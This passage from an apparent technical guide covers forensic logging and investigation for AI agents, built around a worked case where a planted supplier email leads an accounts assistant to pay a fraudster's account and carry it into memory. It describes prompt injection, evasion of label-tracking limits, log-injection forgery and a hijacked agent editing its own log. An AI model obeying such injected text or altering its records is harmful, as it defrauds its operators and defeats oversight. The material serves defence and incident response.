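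These cases show that the method can work, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones. False links seem likely, because a process receives a file's number when it opens the file, whether or not it uses the contents. Links could also be lost when the machine restarts, because kernel maps don't survive a restart unless a program saves and reloads them, and the paper doesn't describe doing this. Flowsh avoids that problem by storing its labels on disk with the files.

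An investigator still needs the interaction's context manifest to find out who could have written the text the model had read, because a `chain_id`, like Agent-Warden's marks, is not a trust label.

### Which delegation an action belongs to

Chains and traces group actions by what triggered them. An investigator may also need to group them by authority, for example to list everything the assistant did on the authority of U1. A *delegation* is the authority that a user or service gives an agent for a task. One delegation can cover several runs and agents, and one agent can work under several delegations at once.

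Mishra and Sharad argue that an ordinary log can't show which actions belong to which delegation. In their example, one agent has two delegations, and the log contains six events in two traces. A trace is a set of calls linked by cause and effect. They suggest dividing the events between the delegations either by trace or by tool:

| Event | Trace | Divided by trace | Divided by tool | A third way |
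|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in Drive | A | First | First | First |
| Read messages in Slack | B | Second | Second | Second |
| Read another file in Drive | A | First | First | First |
| Read a page in Confluence | B | Second | Second | Second |
| Post a message in Slack | B | Second | Second | First |
| Write a file in Drive | A | First | First | Second |

The example doesn't work as printed because trace A contains all the Drive events and nothing else, so both of the paper's divisions give the same answer. The last column, which isn't in the paper, fixes this with a division in which the first delegation reads two files and posts a message about them, while the second reads Slack and Confluence and writes up the results. This division is just as plausible and fits the same log, but it makes a different delegation responsible for the Slack post.

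The general proof doesn't depend on the example. Let *E* be the set of events, *R* the causal links between them and *a* their recorded attributes, none of which identifies the delegation. The log is then:

*L* = (*E*, *R*, *a*)

For any two different groups of events *S* and *S′*, neither empty nor equal to *E*, the first delegation could contain exactly the events in *S* or exactly those in *S′*, with the rest belonging to the second. The log *L* is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only *L* can determine which is true. Mishra and Sharad call this *non-identifiability*.

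The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the log doesn't record delegations. In practice, other fields often narrow the possibilities. If two employees had each given the agent one task, and every event included the employee's name, it would be easy to divide the events by task. This is difficult when one employee has several tasks running at the same time.

Adding a session or task identifier is of limited help, because a single delegation produces several sessions if it involves several agents or if the agent has to retry it. A flat identifier also can't show that one agent passed part of its authority to another.

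Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation when the action happens. A gateway between the agent and its tools issues each delegation identifier and ties it to a logged-in user or service. The gateway adds this identifier to every tool call, along with a parent identifier if one agent has delegated to another. Each event must include a time, its own identifier, the delegation, the user, the agent, the tool and a standard verb such as "read" or "share". If the delegation is missing, the gateway records it as unknown. Anything the agent reports about its own delegation counts only as a hint.

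In simulated workloads, the median delegation was split across 35 unconnected groups of events when reads ran in parallel and 55 when retries were frequent. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of only 6% and 4% of a delegation's events, respectively. The gateway recovers every event that passes through it by design, because it writes into each record which delegation the event belongs to. In a small test with real tool calls, the gateway added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of calls.

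The information model leaves out the content that led to an action. Mishra and Sharad don't require the gateway to inspect prompts or tool results, and an action caused by an injected instruction belongs to the active delegation like any other action. A search for everything done under U2 would return the December payment and the employee who asked for it, but not E17, which the assistant read a month earlier under U1. To connect the payment to E17, the log needs the delegation identifier on every tool call and a link from N1 to the model call that wrote it.

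### Limiting the growth of links

Permanent labels and links accumulate. Suppose the assistant runs once a week, reads all its earlier notes and saves a new one. After a year, there are 52 notes with 1,326 links between them. If N1 was the first, the other 51 all get the outsider label from it, including notes about suppliers unrelated to Norwood.

Researchers who trace attacks through operating-system logs call this *dependency explosion*. *HADES* (2024), a system for detecting attacks on company networks, describes how it happens in a program that runs for a long time, where a cautious analyst has to treat each input as a possible cause of every later output. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* lists labelling rules that survive rewriting without restricting the agent too much as an open research problem. Existing limits all risk missing something:

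| Limit | Example | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new group for each unit of work | AgentLoupe does this for each prompt, HADES for each login session | Influence that passes from one unit to the next, unless a link connects them |
| Remove labels after a set time | *Marlin* (2024), a detector that works on system logs; also an option in AgentLoupe | An attack that stays dormant for longer |
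| Stop after a set number of steps | Marlin | An attack that passes through extra files or notes |
| Ignore weak links | MemLineage | Influence that looks weaker at each step |

The second and third limits are the easiest to exploit. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, warned that attackers can evade fading labels by waiting or by adding intermediate steps. Waiting is easy with agents because a note about a supplier may sit unused until the next invoice. For this reason, the tracker in *Ghost in the Agent* can reload its labels days later.

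The threshold in MemLineage can fail less obviously. Each memory entry *c* has links to its source entries *p*, and each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the source seems to have shaped the entry. Higher trust numbers mean less trusted content, and the rule is:

trust(*c*) = max trust(*p*), taken over every source *p* with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

Ouyang and Hou simulated a chain of summaries in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before, giving weights of about 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the label remains through four summaries and is lost at the fifth. When no link is strong enough, MemLineage labels the entry as trusted by default, so a long enough chain turns an outsider's text into trusted memory. Ouyang and Hou mention that a company can reverse this default if it accepts more false alarms,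 and it clearly should do so for a log.

A system that blocks actions has to apply such limits while the agent is running, but a log can keep every link and apply the limits only when someone searches it. An investigator looking into the December payment could start with strong links from the past month, then widen the search if that finds nothing useful. The company can also slow the growth by having the harness load only notes about the supplier being paid. N1 would then never enter the context of a payment to any other supplier, and notes saved during those payments wouldn't inherit its label.

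## Protecting the log and limiting what it stores

An investigator who traces the December payment back to E17 relies on month-old records that someone may have changed. A fraudster would gain from relabelling E17 as staff mail. The agent might also make the change itself, because an agent that can run commands can edit any file its user account can edit, and a planted instruction could cause it to edit its own log.

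### Keeping the agent away from the log

The harness should send its entries to a separate program, the recorder, which runs under its own account and preferably on another machine. The harness's credentials let it add entries but not change, delete or read them. Reading is blocked because a hijacked agent could exploit a log full of other people's mail. Investigators can read the log but not write to it. The recorder saves entries to write-once storage that prevents them from being changed or deleted before a set date.

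An outsider can also forge entries without any access to the log's storage. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes log injection, in which an attacker's text contains line breaks and the logging code writes them out unchanged, so whatever follows a break looks like a separate, genuine entry. If the accounts assistant kept a plain-text log, E17 could include a convincing `label_cleared` record for account 9028. A standard JSON encoder prevents this by turning line breaks inside the email into ordinary characters.

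### LogAct: no action without an entry

In most harnesses, nothing forces the program to write a tool-call record before it runs the tool, so a bug or a hijacked process can skip the record. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, make the entry a condition of acting. They split the agent into components that communicate through a shared, append-only log:

1. The driver calls the model, logs the reply and appends any action the model requests as an *intention*.
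2. One or more voters read the intention and append their votes.
3. The decider counts the votes and appends a decision to commit or abort.
4. The executor runs committed actions and appends the results.

Each component may append only certain types of entry. The executor is the most exposed because it runs code the model has written. It can append results but not votes or decisions, so an attacker who took it over could not use it to approve a payment in the log. The attacker could still make it report false results or misuse any access it has to the bank. The log would then be wrong even though nobody had altered it, and the company would have to compare it with the bank's own list of transactions to find the errors.

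The log takes up little space. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 KB, of which 70 KB was the system prompt. The voters are a bigger burden because they slow the agent and reduce task completion. On AgentDojo, attacks on an older model succeeded 48.2% of the time without voters and 1.4% with a rule-based voter, but task completion without attacks fell from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the first, raised completion to 78.4%. With both voters, the average task took 12.2 seconds instead of 6.7. Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote the rules with help from a model that had analyzed runs on the same benchmark, so unfamiliar attacks would probably succeed more often. A company that only wants the log can set the decider to commit every intention without waiting for votes.

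The tests also did not implement the full design, because the driver ran alongside the executor. For Claude Code, the researchers used hooks that log each action and wait for a decision before the action runs. Hooks are practical for a third-party agent, but they capture less than a harness built around the log.

Entries written before an action also help after a crash. In one test, the researchers stopped an agent that had processed 1,184 of 2,000 folders. A second agent read the first one's logged intentions, checked the output file and finished the other 816. Letting a model read logged text is risky, though, because the text may contain an injection. If the log contains a committed payment but no result, the harness should check with the bank whether the money moved before retrying.

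### A three-entry hash chain

Someone who administers the storage may still be able to replace the whole log. A *hash chain* helps to expose this by including each entry's hash in the next one. If *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here is a chain for part of the Norwood run, with invented four-character hashes. Real ones are much longer.

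| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E17 has the label "outsider" | 0000 | 5b1e |
| 2 | M3's input included U1, E17.a and S4 | 5b1e | c90a |
| 3 | T3 requested a payment to 9028 | c90a | 27f4 |

If someone changes the label in entry 1 to "staff", the entry's hash changes, for example to 81d3, but entry 2 still contains 5b1e. If someone deletes entry 2, entry 3 refers to a hash that no remaining entry has. Swapping entries breaks the chain in the same way.

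The last entry is less secure because no later entry would reveal a change to it. Someone could change 9028 to 4471 in entry 3 and recalculate its hash. An attacker could also alter entry 1 and recalculate all three hashes, which needs no secret key and leaves the chain consistent. To catch this, someone has to keep a copy of 27f4 where the attacker can't change it, which is called *anchoring*. With that one value, an investigator can detect a change to any of the three entries.

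Even an anchored chain doesn't show that the entries were true when written or that the log is complete. If the boundary table had wrongly listed the mailbox as "staff", the chain would preserve the wrong label. If the harness had never sent the record for E17, the chain would start at M3 and pass every check. M3's reference to the missing email would reveal that gap, but if the manifest had omitted the email too, the log would contain no sign of it.

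### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed Agent Flight Recorder for disputes in which the company running the agent might want to rewrite the log. It adds two layers to a hash chain.

The first is a *Merkle tree* for each batch of entries, usually 100. The recorder hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that T3 belongs to a batch, the company needs to supply only about seven other hashes, so it doesn't have to disclose the other 99 entries. The recorder then links the batches. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the value for anchoring is:

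*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

The second layer publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, along with a reference to the previous value. No log content leaves the company.

The researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and checked whether the system noticed:

| Change | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
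| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Produce a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed two changes, both to the last entry, as in the Norwood example. Merkle trees caught them because the recorder had saved each entry's hash when it closed the batch, but that works only if the attacker can't replace the saved hashes too. The last row matters most in a dispute, because an attacker who recalculates everything has in effect produced a second version that only the published values can expose.

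The overhead is small. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON, so it adds about 27 microseconds. The paper gives the added time as 48 microseconds, but that is the total. About one entry in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch, which is still short compared with a model call.

At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the values for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering. If a log uses 100-entry batches and records one entry per second, an attacker who takes over the machine can rewrite up to the last 100 seconds. Everything the recorder writes after the takeover is also suspect.

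Most companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree on one beforehand. They didn't test these alternatives. For the accounts assistant, sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service every few minutes would probably be enough. For hosted agents, *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source, hash-chained log that the vendor runs and the customer can verify.

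None of this reveals an entry that the recorder never received. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could prove that the gateway was running unmodified, published code, which would make the recorder harder to bypass. They haven't built this yet.

### Full copies, redaction, encryption and hashes

A well-protected log can still do harm if it leaks. The accounts assistant's log would contain staff email, suppliers' bank details, any passwords that turned up in tool results, and messages from people who had no idea that a company was recording them. There are four main ways to store this text:

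| Method | What an investigator can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | Search, match values and replay calls | Anyone who gets into the log can read everything |
| Redaction | Read whatever remains | It can miss secrets and remove evidence |
| Encryption with separate keys | Everything, after someone releases the keys | Losing the keys means losing the evidence |
| Hashes only | Confirm that a surviving copy is the right one | No search or replay, and attackers can guess short values |

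The best default is to store encrypted full copies and redact only passwords and other credentials. If the company redacted account numbers, 9028 would disappear from the log, and no one could match the payment to the email. An investigator usually needs to know only which credential the agent read, so the harness can replace a password with a name such as "bank key 3". The harness should run the manifest's `rebuilds` check before redacting, because the redacted pieces won't reproduce the request the model received.

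Redaction code is easy to get wrong, and language models may miss the mistakes. Yuan and colleagues tested models on 101 real logging security issues from 63 open-source projects, and most models identified fewer than 20% of the cases of faulty redaction. A better check is to send a fake password through the system and search the log for it.

Encryption lets a company disclose a few entries without opening the whole log. Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, then a key for each entry from the batch key. An auditor who needs three entries gets three keys and can't work out the others. But this relies on the company's cooperation, and a court order for the batch key would open the whole batch.

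It also makes deletion awkward. Deleting the key to one email doesn't erase the email while the batch key exists, because the system can generate the same key again. To erase the email, the company has to destroy or replace the key material for the batch. A company that expects deletion requests could instead create a random key for each stored item and keep the keys in a separate system. Deleting one item's key and any backups of it would then make only that item unreadable.

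Deleting content doesn't break the hash chain if the content is stored separately and the chain covers only small records that contain its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues use this arrangement. They say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what someone could still learn from the remaining records.

### Why someone can guess a hashed account number

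No one can reverse a hash function, but an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. Norwood's account number has four digits, so an attacker who finds the hash of "9028" in a stolen log can hash all 10,000 possible numbers and look for the match. Longer account numbers don't help much. An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes per second, so it can try all 100 million eight-digit numbers in 100 seconds.

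Hashing a whole record may not solve the problem if the record is short and predictable. The text of E17 is long and unpredictable, so its hash reveals very little. But S4 might contain only "Norwood Printing, account 4471". Someone who knows the format could then find the number by checking guesses against the hash, even after the company has deleted the record's text.

A *keyed hash* prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so an attacker without the key can't test guesses. The same value still gives the same keyed hash, so a matching program can find that E17 and T3 contain the same account number without decrypting them. The key must be stored separately from the log, because anyone who steals both can test guesses as easily as before. An alternative is to add a long random value to each text before hashing it, and encrypt the random value along with the text. That makes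 it easier to prove to an outsider what a single record contains, but equal texts no longer have equal hashes.

### How much space the log needs

The cost of storage depends mostly on whether the log repeats the full context for every model call. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs a day, with 30 model calls per run and an average context of 160 KB. Copying every context takes:

10,000 × 30 × 160 KB = 48 GB a day

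Most of this is repetition, because each call's context contains nearly everything from the previous one. If the context starts at 80 KB and grows steadily to 240 KB, its average size is 160 KB, but the run contains only 240 KB of different text. The log can store each piece once and use a 2 KB manifest to list the pieces in each call:

10,000 × (240 KB + 30 × 2 KB) = 3 GB a day

That takes one-sixteenth of the space, or about 0.55 TB over six months instead of 8.8 TB, before compression. The other records would add less than 1 GB a day if each run had 90 of them at 1 KB each.

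Sharing pieces between runs saves more space. If the first 80 KB of every context is the same instructions and tool descriptions, storing them once reduces the daily total to about 2.2 GB. The harness has to look for duplicates before encrypting, because copies of the same text encrypted with different keys look unrelated. It also mustn't delete a shared piece until every run that used it has expired.

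### Legal duties and how long to keep the log

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires.

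These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for systems linked to the products in Annex I, but the European Union signed an amending law in July 2026 that postponed both dates:

| Systems | Start date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems linked to the regulated products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

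Systems in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

An assistant that only pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk. Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or a record of who could have written each text, and it sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to comply, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. This is an interpretation of the law, but it gives another reason to log delegations and the exact prompts that people approve.

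Recent guidance from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper for a possible project, NIST asked for comments by 2 April on topics including auditing and non-repudiation (preventing someone from plausibly denying an action). The project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

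*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) recommends securing monitoring systems and collecting and retaining evidence. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. The definition would therefore exclude a case where the accounts assistant followed a fraudster's instructions, but the advice on evidence would still be useful.

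Deleting records after six months is also a poor rule for an agent with memory. If the company deleted E17 in May but the assistant used N1 to pay Norwood in June, an investigator could trace the payment only as far as the note. The company should keep the record and encrypted text of E17 until six months after N1 and all notes based on it are no longer in use. If data protection law requires it to delete the email sooner, it should also delete the notes based on the email or have an employee confirm the account number independently.

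## Investigating a suspected injection from the log

Suppose nobody at the company confirmed Norwood's new account. On 3 December 2026, Norwood phones to ask why two invoices are still unpaid. The bank's records show two payments in Norwood's name, both to account 9028. The assistant made the first (T3) on 12 November, after reading email E17, and the second (T5) on 1 December, after loading note N1. An investigator has to find out whether someone planted that account number and what else it has affected.

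The work goes in this order:

1. Preserve the records.
2. Start from the harmful action.
3. List the content that was in its context.
4. Find earlier texts that match the action.
5. Test whether those texts influenced it.
6. Trace the source to its author.
7. Search forward for every run that read the same content.

A suspicious email is a poor starting point because a company mailbox contains many of them, and most will have nothing to do with the loss.

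### Preserving the records

The company should contact the bank first, because the bank may still be able to recall the December payment. Then the company has to stop the assistant from paying anyone else. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) recommends having a tested procedure to halt an agent, revoke its credentials and cancel its queued actions. The harness should also stop loading N1, but the company should keep the note as evidence.

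The investigator suspends the log's deletion schedule and copies the records of runs R52 and R78, with the stored texts and the keys to decrypt them. Some of the evidence is in other systems: the original email with its full headers, the edit history of supplier record S4, and the bank's list of transactions. The investigator also needs version 8 of the boundary table, since the label on E17 depends on it.

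Before relying on the copies, the investigator checks the hash chain against the anchored value. For each copy, a separate list records the hash, who made the copy, and when, so that someone can later show that the copies haven't changed. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US investment firm that works with intelligence agencies, advises companies to prepare instructions for this chain of custody, and procedures for reproducing incidents, before they deploy an AI system. It also warns in its guidebook that finding the cause of an incident can take weeks.

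### Working back from the payment

Investigators of ordinary computer intrusions have long worked backwards from an alert. *SherAgent* (2026) traces the method to BackTracker, which follows chains of events through a system's audit log. *Minos* (2026) defines the aim formally. If *E* is the set of recorded events and *e*₀ is the alert, the investigator wants:

*G*\* = {*e* ∈ *E* : *e* is a causal ancestor of *e*₀ and belongs to the attack}

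This set should be as small as possible without leaving anything out. In an agent's log, a program can't compute it directly, because a manifest shows only that a text was available to the model. A backward query therefore returns possible causes:

```
trace_back(action):
    queue   = [action.chosen_in]
    visited = empty set
    sources = empty list

    while queue is not empty:
        call = remove the first item from queue
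        if call is in visited: continue
        add call to visited

        if manifest(call) is missing:
            add ("gap", call) to sources
            continue

        for each piece in manifest(call).pieces:
            if piece is an earlier model reply:
                add the call that wrote it to queue
            else:
                item = record(piece.ref)
                add (item, item.label, piece.part, call) to sources
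                if an agent saved or sent item:
                    add the call that chose to do so to queue
                if a tool call fetched item:
                    add the call that chose the fetch to queue

    return sources, least trusted first
```

For the December payment, the query starts with M6, the model call that chose it. M6's manifest lists the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request (U2) and N1. The record for N1 leads to M4, the November call that saved it, and M4's manifest leads to E17. The query returns eight texts, and only E17 and N1 have an outsider's label.

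Next, the investigator should match each argument separately. Wang and colleagues note that the recipient, subject and body of an email an agent sends may each come from a different place. Here the payee's name appears in several texts, including both users' requests. The number 9028 appears in N1, in the assistant's November replies and in E17, which has the earliest sequence number of these. The investigator has to leave out the result of the payment, because a bank's confirmation often repeats the account number and can't be where the number came from.

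If a manifest is missing, the query stops there. According to *SherAgent*, searches that follow links between records also stop when a record is missing. The investigator can then search all the stored text for 9028 and the sender's address. Any match is a lead, but without the manifest it doesn't show that the model had read the text.

### Testing influence and the rival explanations

In the replay of M3 described earlier, the assistant paid at once in 18 of 20 runs with the email's line about instant payments, and in 1 of 20 without it. Suppose the investigator also changes the account number in the email to 6153, and the assistant pays in 18 of 20 runs, always to 6153. When the investigator replays M6 with the same change to N1, the assistant pays to 6153 in all 20 runs. The email therefore influenced both the decision to pay without asking and the choice of account, and the note carried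 its influence on the choice of account into December.

Other things may also have contributed to the loss.

**Model error.** Agents can make unauthorised payments without any attack. Yun and colleagues took their forensic cases from 694 simulated banking runs, and 5 of the 23 incidents in those runs happened when no attack had reached the agent. In the Norwood case, the assistant paid at once in 1 of the 20 runs without the suspicious line, which gives a rough idea of how often it would have done so anyway. If 9028 had appeared nowhere in the recorded input, the investigator would have to suspect that the model had invented it or that some text had reached the model without being recorded.

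**An ambiguous request.** The employee asked the assistant to pay Norwood but didn't say which account to use if two sources disagreed. The investigator can replay M3 with the words "use the account in the supplier database" added to the request. If the assistant then pays 4471 nearly every time, clearer instructions would probably have prevented the loss, even though the email also influenced the payment. Both findings belong in the report, because the company can fix its instructions more easily than it can catch the fraudster.

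The trusted record S4 listed account 4471, and its edit history shows no change since 2024, so it can't be the source of 9028. If S4 had contained 9028, the label "staff" would still have been correct, and the assistant would have acted properly on a wrong record. The investigation would then have moved to the employee who edited S4. The same fraudster might have given that employee the number by phone.

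The cause also affects how a company classifies the incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident in a way that excludes prompt injection but could cover a serious model error. NIST also plans separate response guidance for attacks on AI systems and for their misuse or malfunction. An investigator who can't tell an injection from a model error should say so instead of choosing the more convenient category.

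### From the email to its author, and forward to other runs

The label on E17 covers anyone who knows the mailbox's address. The investigator reads the original headers to narrow that down. Suppose they show that the message came from a server not authorised to send mail for Norwood's domain, and Norwood confirms that it sent no such email and has not changed banks. This is good evidence that the email was fraudulent, but it doesn't identify the author. The bank can find out who holds account 9028, though that person may only be moving money for somebody else.

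A backward search explains the payments the company already knows about. *Provenance analysis*, as *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes it, also runs forward from a cause to its later effects:

```
trace_forward(item):
    queue = every incoming item where
                the text has the same hash as item's text
                or the text contains "9028"
    visited = empty set
    reached = empty list

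    while queue is not empty:
        x = remove the first item from queue
        if x is in visited: continue
        add x to visited

        for each manifest that lists x:
            call = manifest.id
            add (manifest.run, call, manifest.reply.tool_calls) to reached
            add the reply from call to queue
            add everything that call saved, sent or fetched to queue

    return reached, most dangerous tools first
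```

The query compares hashes of the converted text. Copies of one message in different mailboxes have different headers, so hashes of the original emails would differ even if the wording were identical. The search for 9028 finds versions with small changes in wording.

Suppose the query finds three runs, two of which are the known payments. In the third, R60, the purchasing team's agent read a copy of the same email (E31) and told an employee that Norwood had a new account. The agent made no payment, but the employee might, so somebody needs to warn them. The query reports only exposure, so in a large company it may return hundreds of harmless runs. Sorting by tool puts payments and outgoing messages at the top.

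### The Norwood timeline and finding

The timeline uses UTC throughout and gives the record behind each line:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov 2026, 17:40 | The email reaches the accounts mailbox | Mail server log |
| 12 Nov, 09:13 | An employee asks the assistant to pay Norwood | U1 |
| 12 Nov, 09:14 | The assistant reads the email, then the supplier record listing 4471 | E17, S4 |
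| 12 Nov, 09:14 | The model, with both texts in its input, requests a payment to 9028, and the bank accepts it | M3, T3, bank reference 88120 |
| 12 Nov, 09:15 | The assistant saves 9028 as Norwood's account | T4, N1 |
| 19 Nov, 14:20 | The purchasing agent reads a copy of the email and passes on the new account number | E31, R60 |
| 1 Dec, 10:02 | The assistant loads the note and pays 9028 again | N1, M6, T5 |
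| 3 Dec, 11:30 | Norwood reports two unpaid invoices and denies changing banks | Employee's call note |
| 4 Dec | The investigator replays M3 and M6 | Replay results |

The finding might read:

> The assistant's input contained all of E17, an email from outside the company, when it chose payment T3. The account number in T3 appears in E17 and nowhere else in that input. In replays, removing the line about instant payments cut immediate payments from 18 of 20 to 1 of 20, and changing the account number in the email changed the account paid. The assistant saved the number in note N1, and changing it there in replays changed the account paid in December (T5). Norwood denies sending E17. The evidence does not show who wrote it.

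### Grading and wording the findings

Each statement should claim no more than its evidence supports. Four grades are enough for most reports:

| Grade | Evidence needed | Suitable wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | A complete manifest that lists the text | "E17 was in the input when the assistant chose T3" | "E17 led to T3" |
| Matched | Exposure, plus a search of the whole input | "The account in T3 appears in E17 and nowhere else in the input" | "The assistant copied the account from E17" |
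| Influence shown by replay | Repeated replays with and without the text | "Removing the line cut immediate payments from 18 of 20 to 1 of 20" | "The line always makes the assistant pay at once" |
| Undetermined | A missing record or an inconclusive test | "M3's manifest is missing, so the log does not show whether the model received E17" | "There was no injection" |

A report can grade the parts of an action separately. If the investigator hadn't done the replay with 6153, the report would grade the payment's timing "influence shown" but its account number only "matched".

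"Undetermined" should be a common result. Yun and colleagues could not resolve 277 of their 694 runs under fixed rules for what the user had authorised. They also tried a removal test on the one case that qualified. The incident didn't recur in two replays of the original run or in two with the suspect input removed, so the test provided no evidence about whether that input had influenced the agent.

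HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues for investigating harm by groups of agents, grades the whole body of evidence. Its tiers have names that look like the email identifiers here but are unrelated to them:

| Tier | Evidence | What the investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the log | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed log with proof that nobody has changed it or left out entries on the recorded channels | What the log contains, and advice on repairs |
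| E2 | E1 plus replays, with error ranges and the limits of the search | A cause |
| E3 | E2 plus independent records from separately controlled systems | The person or organisation responsible |

"Exposed" and "matched" both fall under E1, and "influence shown by replay" falls under E2. HANSARD is stricter about the log, and rates even a perfect replay as E0 if the log is unsealed. The company also has to publish a *readiness profile* before the system runs, listing the channels it records and the thresholds it will use, so that a court can tell evidence the company never planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

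To support a claim of cause, HANSARD compares the chance of harm with and without an event *X*:

*v*(*X*) = P(harm) − P(harm without *X*)

If an immediate payment is treated as the harm, the line in E17 has an effect of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.58–0.93. The lower end of that interval must be above a threshold the company declared beforehand. If the search finds no cause, the report must state the search's limits. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour never counts as a cause.

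The design's main concern is *attribution laundering*, in which several interchangeable agents share a harmful act so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Suppose agent A pays the fraudster, but agent B would have paid if A hadn't. Removing A has no effect, and neither does removing B. HANSARD looks for this by replaying the run without A while keeping B inactive, as it was in the real run. The payment then disappears, so A counts as a cause. HANSARD also calculates a *synergy residual* over the set of agents 𝒜:

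*ρ* = (*v*(𝒜) − Σ *v*(*a*)) / *v*(𝒜)

In this example *v*(𝒜) is 1 and both individual effects are 0, so *ρ* = 1, and the harm came from the combination. If both agents had been necessary, each individual effect would be 1 and *ρ* would be −1.

HANSARD's rule that evidence gathered afterwards can't raise a tier seems too strict for a case like Norwood. The bank and the mail provider keep records that the company doesn't control, and a court would surely consider them even if nobody had agreed on a format in advance. But the rule against naming a culprit from a single log is good. Sardianos and colleagues haven't built the system or calibrated *ρ*, so for now the tiers are more useful than the formulas.

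### Why a correct guess is not evidence

Yun and colleagues' study shows what goes wrong when an investigator skips these distinctions. They selected 96 runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank, regardless of whether an attack had succeeded. Sixty-four contained a suitable action, such as a transfer, with a value to trace. For each one, two language models acting as investigators, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered three questions:

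1. Does the value appear in the user's real request?
2. Which earlier outside records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite as its basis?

In some tests, the readers also had the table that matches short names such as "in-3" to records. In 28 cases, nobody could answer the third question without this table, so the right answer for readers who lacked it was that the evidence was insufficient.

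| Reader | Table supplied | Correctly declined | Supported finding | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Sonnet's 26 unsupported claims are a problem even though 22 were right, because the other four rested on the same kind of evidence and someone with only the supplied records couldn't tell them apart. A reader that assumes the agent cited the record containing the account number has assumed what it was supposed to establish.

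For the bill cited as "in-3", Sonnet named the bill with and without the table, but the evidence supported that answer only with the table. Across all 64 cases, the table raised Sonnet's justified answers to the third question from 26 to 49, but its agreement with the full record rose only from 46 to 49. The table therefore mainly turned correct guesses into findings that someone could check. For Luna, justified answers rose from 38 to 49 and agreement from 43 to 49.

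Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem. Without the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 of the 64 cases. Replacing "in-3" with a meaningless label reduced Luna's unsupported claims in the 28 cases from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. Giving the readers the agent's own explanation didn't help them find where a value had appeared. Luna's score fell from 60 of 64 to 55, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

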